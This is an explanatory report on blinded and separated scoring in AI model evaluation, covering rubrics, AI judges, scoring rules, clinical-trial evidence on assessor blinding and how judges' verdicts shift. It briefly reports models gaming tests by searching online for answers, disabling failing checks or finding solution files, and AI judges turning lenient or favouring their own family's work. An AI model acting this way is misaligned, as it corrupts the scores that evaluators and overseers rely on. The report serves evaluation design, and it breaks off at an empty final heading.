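# Blinded and separated scoring in AI model evaluation: effects on gaming and accuracy

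## What is hidden from whom when an AI model is scored?

In blinded scoring of an AI model's work, someone involved in the marking lacks information that might sway them, such as the name of the company that built the model or the number of points a criterion carries. In separated scoring, one person reads the work and another person, or a computer program, works out the mark. Medicine, sport and school examinations used such arrangements long before anyone marked the output of a language model. AI evaluators adopt them to make results harder to rig. The drawback is that judges sometimes need the information that could sway them.

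In this report, the judge is the person or AI system that reads a model's output and decides whether, or how well, it meets a standard. The scorer is the person or program that turns the recorded judgements into a number or a pass/fail result. Judges usually work from a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Scorers work from a scoring rule, which sets the weights, cut-offs and averaging method. "Weights" here means the points attached to criteria, not the numerical parameters inside a model.

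Many AI tests need no judge, because a program can compare a multiple-choice answer with a key. Open-ended tasks are different. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, defines them as tasks with many possible correct responses. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a preprint that borrows its methods from wargame refereeing, compares them to a philosophy PhD examination, where the mark reflects the examiner as well as the work.

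An AI judge is a language model that grades answers in place of a human examiner. A program sends it the task, the answer and one or more criteria, and the model returns a verdict, often with a short reason. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for "large language model". Much of its appeal is how many verdicts it can produce. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 1,100 law and finance questions with 19,356 criteria in total, and ran each evaluation three times, which comes to more than 1.1 million verdicts. Human experts are far slower. In *GDPval* (2025), a test built on professional work tasks, they took over an hour on average for each comparison of finished pieces of work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts AI judges provided that evaluators check a representative sample of their verdicts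 against human ones.

### One answer, from task to published score

One of the questions that Akyürek and colleagues put to the models concerns a lawyer in New Hampshire whose client filmed a police officer during a warrantless search of the client's house. The officer arrested the client in his driveway, and because the video has sound, the client is under indictment for felony wiretapping. The models had to propose the best defence strategy before trial.

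An expert wrote the rubric for the question and a second expert reviewed it. Each criterion is a statement that is either true or false of the answer, with a nonzero whole-number weight from −10 to +10. Citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, which the rubric treats as the prevailing law in that federal circuit, earns 10 points. Arguing that the indictment fails if it does not allege a knowing state of mind earns 9. Noting that a driveway is often in public view earns 7, and noting that New Hampshire's wiretapping statute differs from that of Massachusetts earns 5. Mentioning *State v. Gerring* lowers the score because the rubric classes it as "detrimental", a band of weights from −4 to −7.

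The tested model writes its answer. The judge, in this case OpenAI's o4-mini, takes the criteria one at a time and returns a 1 or a 0 for each. A program does the rest:

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of all positive weights)

If the rubric had only the five criteria above and *State v. Gerring* subtracted 5 points, an answer that met every criterion except the one about the driveway would earn 10 + 9 + 5 − 5 = 19 of 31 possible points, a score of 0.61. The leaderboard shows the average of these scores over all the questions, which the program raises to zero if it is negative. The best models in late 2025 reached 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law.

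The arithmetic required no knowledge of law, so an evaluator can give it to someone else. Who chose the rule still matters a good deal, because the rule affects the score. If every criterion counted for one point, the same five verdicts would give (3 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.50.

The scoring rule can change which model ranks first. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) tested 12 models on reconstructing accounting entries for crypto-asset transactions, with three attempts at each task. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest average score, 77.43%. On a stricter measure, the share of tasks on which at least one attempt met every criterion and passed a set of structural checks, Kimi K3 came first with 56.78% and Gemini came third. Neither ranking is firm, because the gaps are small and the paper gives no confidence intervals. But both rules are defensible, and a company selling one of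 these models would prefer the rule that ranks its model higher.

### Who does the judging and who does the scoring

A developer can run the whole evaluation, from writing the task to publishing the score, or an outside evaluator can take over some or all of it. Human experts may write the rubric, act as judges, or both. An AI can replace the human judges, and a program can replace the human scorer.

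*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) divided the scoring of coding tasks among experts, an AI judge and a program. The experts chose 11 dimensions of quality and gave accuracy 50% of the weight, code quality 35% and user experience 15%. The AI judge scored each dimension 0, 1 or 2, and the program combined the results. *GDPval* relied much more on human judges. Experts ranked unlabelled pieces of work against each other, and the scoring that followed was little more than counting wins. Such a ranking is close to an overall judgement, which is a score the judge gives directly, without a fixed scoring rule.

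Readers of a published score often cannot tell who did each part of the scoring. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, has a template with blanks for the institutional affiliation of whoever developed the answer key or rubric, and for the graders' qualifications or the model behind an automatic grader. The affiliations matter because the jobs are only nominally separate if one developer writes the rubric, runs the judge and owns the scoring program. In a subtler case, the law and finance test used a judge built by OpenAI, and OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored highest. A reader would want to know about this tie, although it is not evidence of favouritism and Akyürek and colleagues did check the judge against human experts on GPT-5's answers.

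### What each design hides

Identity blinding keeps the judge from knowing which model or developer produced the output. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the steps: removing names and, where possible, telltale formatting, relabeling the responses with neutral labels such as "Answer 1" and "Answer 2", reshuffling them for each judge, and storing the key where no judge can reach it. Some studies hide more than identity. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), human evaluators saw transcripts under random codes and did not know the study's hypothesis or that the transcripts came in matched pairs.

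Even when a model's name is hidden, the text of its answer may reveal which model wrote it. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) leaves the model's name, the configuration label and the file paths out of the judging request, but passes on the answer unaltered, including any habits of style that might identify the model. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) bases its main analysis on answers without citations, because a doctor might recognise a product from the sources it cites.

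Stakes blinding hides the consequences of a verdict, such as a product release or a lost contract, from the judge. In *Context Over Content* (2026), AI judges tended to become more lenient when their instructions mentioned that the tested model might face retraining or decommissioning.

In separated scoring, the judge assesses the work and a separate scorer computes the score, but this does not in itself hide anything. In the crypto accounting test the judge "holds no authority over weights, thresholds, or gates", as Khattab and colleagues put it. When the weights are also hidden, the judge sees the criteria but not how much each one counts. An evaluator can separate the scoring without hiding the weights. In *MyPCBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate a desktop computer, a program computes the weighted total, but the judge's prompt seems to state an item's weight whenever it differs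 from the default. A judge shown those weights cannot set the total, but can tell roughly which verdicts will affect it most.

A hidden rubric is one that the evaluator keeps from the developer and from the model under test.

"Blinded rubric" can mean that the judge does not see part of the rubric, which guards against a judge who decides what total an answer deserves and then fills in the verdicts to reach it. It can also mean that the tested party does not see the rubric, which guards against a developer or model that learns the criteria and produces whatever they reward. Protecting against one of these threats does not protect against the other. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), for example, the tested system receives the task and source files but no rubric, while the judge receives the rubric but not the names of the competitors.

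A judge can't grade against criteria without seeing them. The psychiatric evaluators still had the answer key, though they were blind to nearly everything else. In practice, hiding a rubric from the judge means hiding its weights and cut-offs, unless the judge gives an overall judgement without using criteria.

Timing matters on the tested party's side. The models in the law and finance test did not see the rubric while they answered. But Akyürek and colleagues published all 1,100 tasks with their criteria, so any developer can now train on them, and they kept back a private set to watch for that. "The model did not see the rubric" is therefore a much weaker claim than "the developer has never seen the rubric". (The "double-blind" pilot that Google DeepMind (2026) announced, and that Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe, uses the term in yet another way: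 the model's owner does not see the test prompts, and the evaluator does not see the model's parameters.)

### Four parties who can game a score

Gaming means raising a score without a matching gain in the quality the score is meant to measure. It need not involve bad intent, and identifying it requires a second assessment of quality. In *PReMISE* (2026), when an AI judge gives a response 7 or more out of 10, a second AI system decides, independently of the judge's reasoning, whether the response earned the score or exploited the rubric. The second system can also be wrong.

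A developer can game a score by training on leaked questions, or by trying many versions in private and publishing the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a laboratory that tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site. The model can also game the score during the test, without the developer's help. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists models that search for benchmark answers online, disable failing checks or find solution files left in the test environment. A judge can favour one model, knowingly or not. The evaluating organisation picks the tasks, the judge and the scoring rule, and if it picks the rule after seeing the results, it can come close to choosing which model wins.

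The table follows from the definitions alone. How well each obstacle holds up in practice is a matter for evidence.

| Design | Who lacks what | Whose gaming it obstructs | Who stays free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity blinding | Judge lacks the names of model and developer | A judge with a favourite | Developer, model, evaluating organisation |
| Stakes blinding | Judge lacks the consequences of the verdict | A judge who wants, or fears, a particular consequence | Developer, model, evaluating organisation |
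| Hidden weights | Judge lacks the point values | A judge who aims for a particular total | A judge who is generous on every criterion; developer, model, evaluating organisation |
| Hidden rubric | Developer and model lack the criteria | A developer who trains to the criteria; a model that writes to them | Judge, evaluating organisation |
| Separated scoring | Nobody need lack anything | A judge who would adjust the total; the evaluating organisation, if an outsider computes the score by a rule fixed in advance | A judge who shades single verdicts; developer, model |

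The evaluating organisation appears in the last column of almost every row. The main restraint on it is openness. Khattab and colleagues froze their rubrics and stored every verdict, so that each published score follows from the records. Hiding a rubric makes it harder for outsiders to check scores in this way. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members of the International Network agree that evaluations should be transparent and in principle repeatable, but list what evaluators should and should not share as an open question.

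### Two judges can agree and both be wrong

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent scorings of the same output agree. Validity is how well a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure.

Suppose a judge must decide whether each of ten answers to the wiretapping question cites a real precedent. Six do, and the other four cite cases that the model invented, with convincing names. Judges A and B pass anything that looks like a citation, so they agree on all ten verdicts, which is perfect reliability, but both report a pass rate of 100% when the truth is 60%. Judge C looks the cases up but makes two mistakes, failing one good answer and passing one bad one. C is the most accurate judge, with eight correct verdicts and a reported pass rate of 60%, but ranking the judges by agreement would put C last because it agrees with A and B on only six answers.

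A and B are biased, meaning their errors go in the same direction each time. C's errors are random, so they go in both directions and tend to cancel out over many answers. Collecting more answers would not correct the bias in A and B, and neither would a majority vote, because A and B would outvote C.

In *Autorubric* (2026), two AI judges agreed on 78.5% of 2,793 verdicts about research reports. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, which implies that they would have agreed on about 54% of verdicts by chance. They agreed most on the weakest of the three systems tested and least on the strongest. With only three systems, this pattern may not be general, but if it is, scores will be least reliable at the top of the leaderboard, where people care most about the order.

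Agreement with human experts is closer to a test of validity, but experts are an imperfect standard because they often disagree. In the check by Akyürek and colleagues, two experts in law or finance agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589, and o4-mini agreed with the experts at 0.603. In *GDPval*, the automatic grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. A judge could reach these levels of agreement and still make the same mistakes as the experts.

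High agreement does not make a rubric safe from gaming either, according to Epstein's summary of the central finding of *PReMISE*. A judge that agrees with itself may also still be biased. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests on AI judges and measured how many verdicts changed beyond chance. The average was 8.7% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, and the median for five judges from 2026 was 9.7%.

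## Do judges decide differently when they know whose work it is or what depends on the verdict?

An evaluator can test whether a piece of information sways a judge by having the same work judged twice, once with the information and once without it. Medical researchers have made far more such comparisons than AI evaluators have. In most clinical trials, someone judges how well each patient is doing, often knowing which treatment the patient received.

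### Assessors in clinical trials

The outcome assessor in a clinical trial has the same role as the judge in an AI evaluation. Some outcomes, such as whether the patient died, require no judgment. Others depend on the assessor's opinion, such as whether a surgical wound is infected or how severe a depression is. An assessor who hopes a new drug works and knows which patients took it may settle the doubtful cases in its favour.

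Researchers measure this effect with a ratio of odds ratios. Suppose that assessors who don't know the treatments find 40 of 100 treated patients still ill, and 50 of 100 untreated ones. The odds are 40 to 60 in the first group and 50 to 50 in the second, so the odds ratio is 0.67. Assessors who know the treatments find 30 treated patients ill, ten fewer, and the same 50 untreated ones, so their odds ratio is 0.43. Dividing the unblinded odds ratio by the blinded one gives 0.43 ÷ 0.67 = 0.64. A result below 1 means that the treatment looked better to assessors who knew who had received it.

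*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reports a ratio of 0.64 for subjective yes-or-no outcomes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96. The review covered 24 studies of how trial design affects results, but this ratio comes from only one of them, which collected trials where blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome. The review also pooled four studies that mixed subjective and objective outcomes. Their combined ratio was 1.01, so blinding the assessors made almost no difference on average.

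Even if objective outcomes diluted the effect, they cannot fully explain the result. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) analysed subjective outcomes separately in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, better known as MetaBLIND, and still got 1.01 (interval 0.86 to 1.18). Within each of 46 meta-analyses, which combine several trials of the same medical question, they compared the trials that had blinded assessors with those that did not. The bias was no clearer for the most subjective outcomes than for the least subjective.

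The most likely reason the studies disagree is that they held different things constant. In the trials behind the 0.64, blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome in the same trial, so little apart from the blinding could explain why their results differed. Moustgaard and colleagues compared different trials, which can vary in size, patient care and how carefully the researchers ran them, even when they test the same drug. Any of these differences can hide or imitate the effect of blinding.

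Moustgaard and colleagues also had to work out which trials in MetaBLIND had blinded assessors, which was hard because many trials don't report it. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, examined 125 trials from four leading medical journals. In all of them, some of the people involved knew the treatments and the outcome needed an assessor. Only 26% stated that the assessors were blind to the treatments, and 51% did not say either way. Moustgaard and colleagues wrote to researchers for missing details, but counted a trial as unblinded if its status stayed unclear. If some of those trials did have blinded assessors, the two groups were more alike than their labels suggest, which would shrink the measured difference between them.

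An average can also hide biases that run in opposite directions. Page and colleagues list a small group of trials that compared oral and intravenous versions of a drug for a viral infection of the retina. Unblinded assessors in these trials tended to favour the intravenous version, which was the control, although the result could be due to chance.

Helene Moustgaard and Asbjørn Hróbjartsson, who both worked on MetaBLIND, later worked on a study that avoids most of these problems. *Empirical Evidence of Observer Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, by Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues, analysed 66 trials, with 9,451 patients, that had both blinded and unblinded assessment, and found a ratio of 0.71. Two of the same researchers therefore got quite different answers from the two methods, which suggests that the method accounts for much of the disagreement. Trials with two sets of assessors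 may not be typical, though, because researchers may arrange both when they already suspect bias.

Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies of blinding and graded how far readers should trust them. For assessors of yes-or-no outcomes, comparisons within trials gave a ratio of 0.86, which Pitre and colleagues rated as moderately certain. Comparisons between trials gave 0.82, with low certainty, mainly because few of the studies had ruled out other explanations. Only one study adjusted for other flaws in the trials, and its ratio was 1.04. (Pitre and colleagues write that blinding has larger effects in comparisons within trials, but their own pooled figures for these outcomes do not show that.)

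The ratings are low partly because Pitre and colleagues asked whether the bias is large enough to matter, with a threshold of about 10%. They note that they would have rated the evidence on unblinded assessors as moderate if they had asked whether there is any bias at all. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* reaches a more confident conclusion.

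These results conflict less than they seem to, because MetaBLIND's interval extends down to 0.86 and so does not rule out a bias as large as the one Pitre and colleagues found within trials. Unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes probably do rate the treatment they expect to work too favorably, by an amount that varies a good deal between trials. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommended that trials keep blinding as a safeguard.

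The size of the bias does not carry over to AI evaluation, because a doctor examining a patient and a lawyer reading a chatbot's answer have different hopes and different evidence. The lesson about method carries over better. An evaluator can easily show judges the same answer under different labels, and would learn more from that than from comparing a blinded leaderboard with an unblinded one.

Kahan and colleagues found that assessors with no other role in the trial were blind to the treatments in 71% of cases, against 24% for doctors and others who were also caring for the patients. In AI evaluation, someone who has spent weeks setting up a test knows which model is which, so an outside judge is easier to blind.

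### People who rate AI models

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested how a model's reputation affects the people who use it. They gave each of 162 participants one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Each participant first read a page about a model from the same family, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page described the model they were about to use for a third of the participants, a better model for another third, and a weaker one for the rest. A participant could therefore use GPT-3.5 while believing it was GPT-5.

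The participants then worked with the model on three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message to a prospective employer, and inventing funny phrases to fit a set of initials. They rated the model before and after the tasks.

The description clearly affected how people rated the model's intelligence before they used it. Those who had read the flattering page rated it 5.46 out of 7, and those who had read the unflattering one rated it 4.79. Using the model narrowed this gap but, according to Morabito and colleagues, did not close it. The main text gives no significance test for the remaining gap. However, the design made a gap harder to find. The best model could not be oversold or the worst undersold, so people who had read a flattering description were using weaker models on average.

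However, when a GPT-5 judge scored the finished work, people with better models scored higher whichever description they had read. The judge's scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those of human raters, but the human raters' correlation with each other was no higher, and the judge's scores did reflect the differences between models. Changes in participants' opinions of the model tracked whether it had met their expectations and how confident they had become in working with it, rather than the quality of the work.

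Morabito and colleagues conclude that anyone who evaluates models by users' opinions should either hide the model's identity or measure users' expectations and adjust for them. That seems right for satisfaction surveys and for ranking sites where visitors vote. It is less clear how far the result applies to a judge with a rubric. The participants gave a general impression of something they had worked with, while a judge who must decide whether an answer cites a particular precedent has less room to be swayed by expectations. The effects of the description were largest on the most open-ended task, the initials, which would fit this explanation. But that task always came last, so the effects may instead have grown over the session.

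Expectations can also affect researchers who study how AI systems behave. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticised research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend, and compared it to 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. Many of the people who interpreted the apes' signs had also trained the apes and hoped they would succeed. A researcher who designs a test to provoke scheming and then reads the transcripts to see whether the model schemed is in a similar position. The analogy does not measure how often such researchers are wrong, but it is a reason to have someone else read the transcripts, mixed with transcripts from ordinary tasks.

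### AI judges that know the consequences

*Context Over Content* is the most direct test of stakes blinding on AI judges. It used 1,520 responses, which the researchers generated with models or collected from existing datasets before judging began. Most were responses to prompts from HarmBench and WildGuard, two collections of harmful or adversarial requests. The rest answered ordinary questions from MT-Bench.

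Each prompt had four responses: a safe answer, a subtly harmful or misleading one, a refusal, and an openly harmful one. For a prompt about household chemicals, the safe answer warns the reader never to store bleach and ammonia together. The subtly harmful answer describes the reaction between them as general knowledge and leaves out the precautions. Whether that answer passes may depend on how cautious the judge is.

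The judges had to label each response safe or unsafe. In the neutral version, their instructions contained only a standard line about being a helpful assistant. The other three versions added a short notice about what would happen to the models under evaluation:

- models with consistently low scores would undergo mandatory retraining;
- models with consistently low scores would go out of service permanently;
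- models with consistently high scores would go out to millions of users.

Three judges labelled each of the 1,520 responses under all four versions, giving 18,240 judgements. The judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a smaller DeepSeek model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. All three are open-weight models, which anyone can download. The researchers did not test the proprietary models that many evaluators use.

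The paper's main result comes from the smaller DeepSeek model, which labelled 33.1% of the subtly harmful HarmBench answers unsafe with neutral instructions but only 23.3% with the notice about millions of users. The researchers had expected this notice to make judges stricter, since passing a dangerous model would then do more damage. At one point the paper attributes the fall to the threat of permanent shutdown, but under that threat the model labelled 30.8% of the answers unsafe.

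*Context Over Content* presents leniency as the general pattern. Excluding MT-Bench, it makes 72 comparisons between a notice and the neutral version (three judges, three notices, four types of response and two benchmarks). The paper reports that 58 of these went in the lenient direction, but that count includes comparisons in which nothing changed. In its full results, the rate of unsafe verdicts fell in 46 comparisons, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16, so even counting the unchanged ones gives 56, not 58. In six of the unchanged comparisons, the judge had labelled nothing unsafe to begin with, so it could not have become more lenient.

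If the unchanged cases are left out, 46 falls against 16 rises is still a lopsided result. But the falls are not spread evenly:

| Judge | HarmBench: fell / unchanged / rose | WildGuard: fell / unchanged / rose |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9 / 3 / 0 | 1 / 6 / 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11 / 0 / 1 | 5 / 0 / 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 / 0 / 2 | 10 / 1 / 1 |
| All three | 30 / 3 / 3 | 16 / 7 / 13 |

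All three judges became more lenient on HarmBench. On WildGuard, only DeepSeek-V3 clearly did, and the other two became stricter more often than more lenient. The comparisons also aren't independent, because each neutral result is the baseline for three notices. If a judge happened to be unusually strict in the neutral run, all three notices would appear to make it more lenient.

The average effect is also smaller than the paper reports. The paper gives average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across the two benchmarks, depending on the judge and the notice, but averaging the detailed results for those benchmarks gives 0.3 to 2.6 points. The overall average fall is 2.7 points on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard.

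The MT-Bench results include a larger fall than the headline one, from 73.8% to 61.3%, when DeepSeek-V3 judged flawed answers under the notice about millions of users. But all three judges became stricter towards refusals under every notice. For the smaller DeepSeek model, the results cover only 9 to 13 of the 80 responses of each type reported, although the paper reports a usable verdict from every judgement.

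A more basic problem is that the experiment had no placebo. Each notice opened with the words "important context" in capitals and told the judge about a safety programme, an audit or a deployment decision. The neutral version had nothing of similar length. The judges may have been responding to the consequences, or they might have responded the same way to any official-sounding paragraph. A reward and a punishment both made the judges more lenient on HarmBench, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. A notice about something irrelevant, such as the evaluation's file format, would have helped to distinguish the two.

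The researchers also searched the smaller DeepSeek model's written reasoning for mentions of the consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgements. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning will not reveal this bias. That is plausible, but the search itself may have failed. Its terms included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", and some of those words should appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests.

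The remaining evidence is fairly narrow. On the subtly harmful HarmBench answers, every judge became more lenient under every notice, by between 2.3 and 9.8 points. These answers require the most judgment, as subjective outcomes do in medicine. Even an evaluator who is sceptical of this evidence has no reason to mention the stakes to an AI judge, because leaving a sentence out of the instructions takes no extra work. Human judges are harder to blind in this way, because an expert hired to grade a company's unreleased model can guess that a release depends on the result.

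### When a model judges its own answers

An AI judge may also favour answers that it or a related model wrote, which researchers call self-preference. The 2024 reports that established this as a concern studied models that developers have since replaced, so they are poor evidence of the effect's size in 2026.

Self-preference could arise in several ways. The judge might see its own name on the answer, in which case hiding the name would solve the problem. It might recognise its own style. Or it might recognise nothing and score the answer highly because the same training shaped both how it writes and how it judges. Identity blinding would not help in that last case.

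It is also hard to distinguish self-preference from good judgement. The stakes experiment happens to show why. Qwen2.5-72B wrote all the safe answers in that experiment and was also one of the judges. With neutral instructions it wrongly labelled 10.0% of its own safe HarmBench answers unsafe, while DeepSeek-V3 wrongly labelled 14.0% of them unsafe. A model from another company, Llama-3.3-70B, had written the subtly harmful answers, and on those the two judges gave identical rates, 38.7%. So of these two sets of HarmBench answers, Qwen was gentler only on the set it had written. (On WildGuard it was gentler on both sets, though by a wider margin on its own.)

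That looks like self-preference, but Qwen was also the more accurate judge if the answers were as safe as the researchers intended. The difference was six answers out of 150. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed unsafe answers by Qwen and safe answers by Llama. If Qwen judged its own unsafe answers safe more often than equally unsafe ones by Llama, accuracy could not explain that.

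In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, GPT-5 also judged work produced with models from its own family. Its scores correlated with those of human raters at 0.48 when participants had used a Claude model, but at only 0.18 when they had used a GPT model. The lower correlation could come from scoring too harshly as well as too generously, so it does not show that GPT-5 favoured GPT models. But a single figure for a judge's agreement with humans may hide a weakness on one developer's models. Evaluators should therefore report agreement separately for each developer, especially the one that made the judge.

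Morabito and colleagues say it remains unclear whether naming the model behind an answer shifts an AI judge's scores as descriptions shifted their participants' ratings. Researchers could test this easily by giving a judge the same answer several times, under its real author's name, under other models' names and with no name. Any difference between the scores would be an effect of the name. The test would not detect a judge that favours its own style, since the style would be the same each time. To detect that, researchers could have a third model rewrite the answers in a uniform style while keeping their content, then check whether the judge's preference for its own answers shrank.

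Using several judges from different developers partly remedies self-preference. An evaluator can also exclude each judge from scoring answers from its own model family, but then different panels score different models, and one panel may be stricter than another. Giving judges a rubric with specific criteria, rather than asking for an overall judgement, may also reduce self-preference.

### Checking whether the blind worked

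Judges can sometimes recognise a model by its style, so an evaluator who removes the names still has to check whether the judges could tell whose work they were scoring. The experts in *GDPval* spent long enough on each unlabelled comparison to notice a characteristic layout or turn of phrase, especially if they used one of the models every day. Their agreement with each other doesn't show whether they recognised a model, because two experts who both recognised and admired the same one would also agree.

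Medical researchers face a similar problem with side effects. A dry mouth, for example, can lead both patient and doctor to guess that the patient is taking the drug, even though it was supposed to be indistinguishable from the placebo. Kahan and colleagues note that researchers rarely test for this or report it. Pitre and colleagues point out that broken blinds would make blinded trials look more like unblinded ones. This is another reason comparisons between trials may understate the effect of a working blind.

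The simplest way to check blinding is to ask judges which model they think wrote each answer. Judges answer after recording a verdict but before learning anything about the results, and they also say how confident they are and what gave the model away. If each pair contains one answer from model X and one from model Y, a judge who can't tell them apart should be right about half the time. Over 100 pairs, between about 40 and 60 correct guesses is consistent with chance. Seventy correct guesses would mean that the judge could tell the models apart at least some of the time.

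Guessing does not always give 50% accuracy, however. If one developer supplied 70% of the answers in a test with four developers, a judge who named that developer every time would score 70% without recognising anything. A judge who is allowed to answer "don't know" may recognise the source in a few cases and have no idea about the rest, and an overall percentage would hide that difference.

A leak matters only if it affects the verdicts. Suppose that in the example with 70 correct guesses, X's answer won 49 of those 70 pairs but only 11 of the 30 in which the judge guessed wrongly. In those 30 pairs, the judge thought Y's answer was X's, and Y's answer won 19 times. So the answer the judge attributed to X, rightly or wrongly, won 49 + 19 = 68 of the 100 pairs.

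The guess may have followed from the verdict rather than shaped it. If X has the better reputation, a judge who prefers one answer will naturally assume that X wrote it. The evaluator can avoid this problem by asking other people, who don't judge the answers, to guess who wrote each one. Their guesses show whether the author can be identified from the text, but not whether the judges noticed. A stronger test is to attach names to the answers at random, so that some are false, and measure how much the names change the verdicts. Morabito and colleagues did something like this with their descriptions, and told participants about the deception afterwards.

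The same check works on an AI judge, with some adjustments. The evaluator should ask the judge, in a separate request, to guess the author from a list of candidates. That request should leave out the criteria and the earlier verdict. Poor guesses are only weakly reassuring, because a model might favour a familiar style even when it can't name the author.

If judges can still identify the author despite blinding, the evaluator can remove the clues. Removing a product name from a file header is harmless, but removing a clue that is part of the work is riskier. Clear headings and a well-built table may reveal which model wrote a report, but a client would also pay more for them, and a judge who sees only plain text can't give credit for them.

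## What changes when one person judges and another computes the score?

Even after the evaluator removes a model's name, a judge who recognises the model's style, or favours it for some other reason, can still raise its score. Separated scoring limits how much the judge can change the total, but it doesn't remove the preference.

The judge only records verdicts, and a rule that the evaluator fixed beforehand turns them into a score. The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

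S = Σ wₖxₖ

Here xₖ is the verdict on criterion k (1 if the answer meets it, 0 if it doesn't) and wₖ is the weight of that criterion. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) also allows partial credit, so xₖ can be any number from 0 to 1. *LiveMedBench* (2026) keeps the yes-or-no verdicts and, like the law and finance test, gives mistakes negative weights.

A judge who gives an overall judgement can add ten points to a favourite without explaining where they came from. Under a weighted sum, the same judge has to record a false verdict on a particular criterion, and anyone with the answer and the rubric can check it. (Whether computed totals are also more accurate is a separate question.)

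### A biased judge and ten criteria

Suppose ten yes-or-no criteria carry 20, 20, 15, 10, 10, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 5 points, for a total of 100. An answer meets none of them, so it deserves 0. The judge wants to help the model that wrote it, but can give only two false verdicts without being noticed.

A judge who knows the weights will credit the two 20-point criteria and add 40 points, while one who doesn't know them and picks two criteria at random will add 20 points on average, because the average weight is 10. The result of a random pick varies widely, since one of the 45 possible pairs adds 40 points and ten add only 10.

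In general, an informed judge gains the sum of the largest weights among the unmet criteria, while an uninformed one gains the average weight times the number of false verdicts. Hiding the weights is worth the difference between the two, which can easily be zero:

| Situation | Points added if the judge sees the weights | Average points added if the weights are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two false verdicts, weights as above | 40 | 20 |
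| Two false verdicts, every criterion worth 10 points | 20 | 20 |
| Two false verdicts, judge can guess which three criteria weigh most | 40 | 37 |
| Judge credits all ten criteria | 100 | 100 |

The third row is probably the most common in practice, because weights usually follow importance. In *RubricRAG* (2026), the prompt for writing medical rubrics calls for points that "roughly encode importance". Any doctor could guess that telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance earns more than a polite tone. An evaluator could choose weights that nobody would guess, but then the score would no longer reflect what experts consider important. So hidden weights protect best when the judge doesn't know the subject well, or when experts disagree about which criteria matter most.

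The example also assumes that the judge cheats on purpose. A judge who unconsciously favours one model may give it the benefit of the doubt on all borderline criteria, whatever their weights, and hiding the weights would not reduce that bias.

### Does the judge in an AI test see the points?

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests models on health conversations, using criteria that physicians wrote for each one. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapts 79 of the conversations for use in Japan and describes the prompt that HealthBench sends to its AI judge. The prompt contains the conversation and a single criterion, preceded by its points in square brackets. The judge returns true or false with a short explanation, and a program then applies the same formula as in the law and finance test. HealthBench therefore separates judging from computing the score, but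 the judge can still see the weights.

Showing the judge the points complicates HealthBench's prompt. Some criteria describe faults, such as being too wordy, and carry negative points, so the prompt has to tell the judge to decide whether the answer meets the criterion, not whether the answer is good. *CoCA* (2026) gives its judge very similar instructions but shows it only the task, the response and the numbered criteria. The scoring formula applies the points later. HealthBench's judge could presumably work without seeing the points too.

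A result from Hisada and colleagues suggests that the points attached to each criterion might sway an AI judge. They had the same responses judged against the translated original criteria and against versions that Japanese physicians had revised. Verdicts changed on 7.3% of the criteria that were identical in both versions, which is the noise from running the judge twice. They changed on 17.7% of criteria with new wording and on 51.8% of criteria with new points. But the physicians changed the points of only 14 criteria, and may have reworded some of those too. Running the same judge on the same criteria with and without the points would take little effort and would settle the matter.

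The Japanese revision also revealed a drawback of having a program compute the total. One original criterion deducted 8 points for good first-aid advice. A doctor giving an overall judgement would probably have ignored the misplaced minus sign, but a program subtracts the points every time. One case both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medication. Over a third of the problems that the physicians corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics, not from translation or differences between countries.

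### Search engines and machine translation

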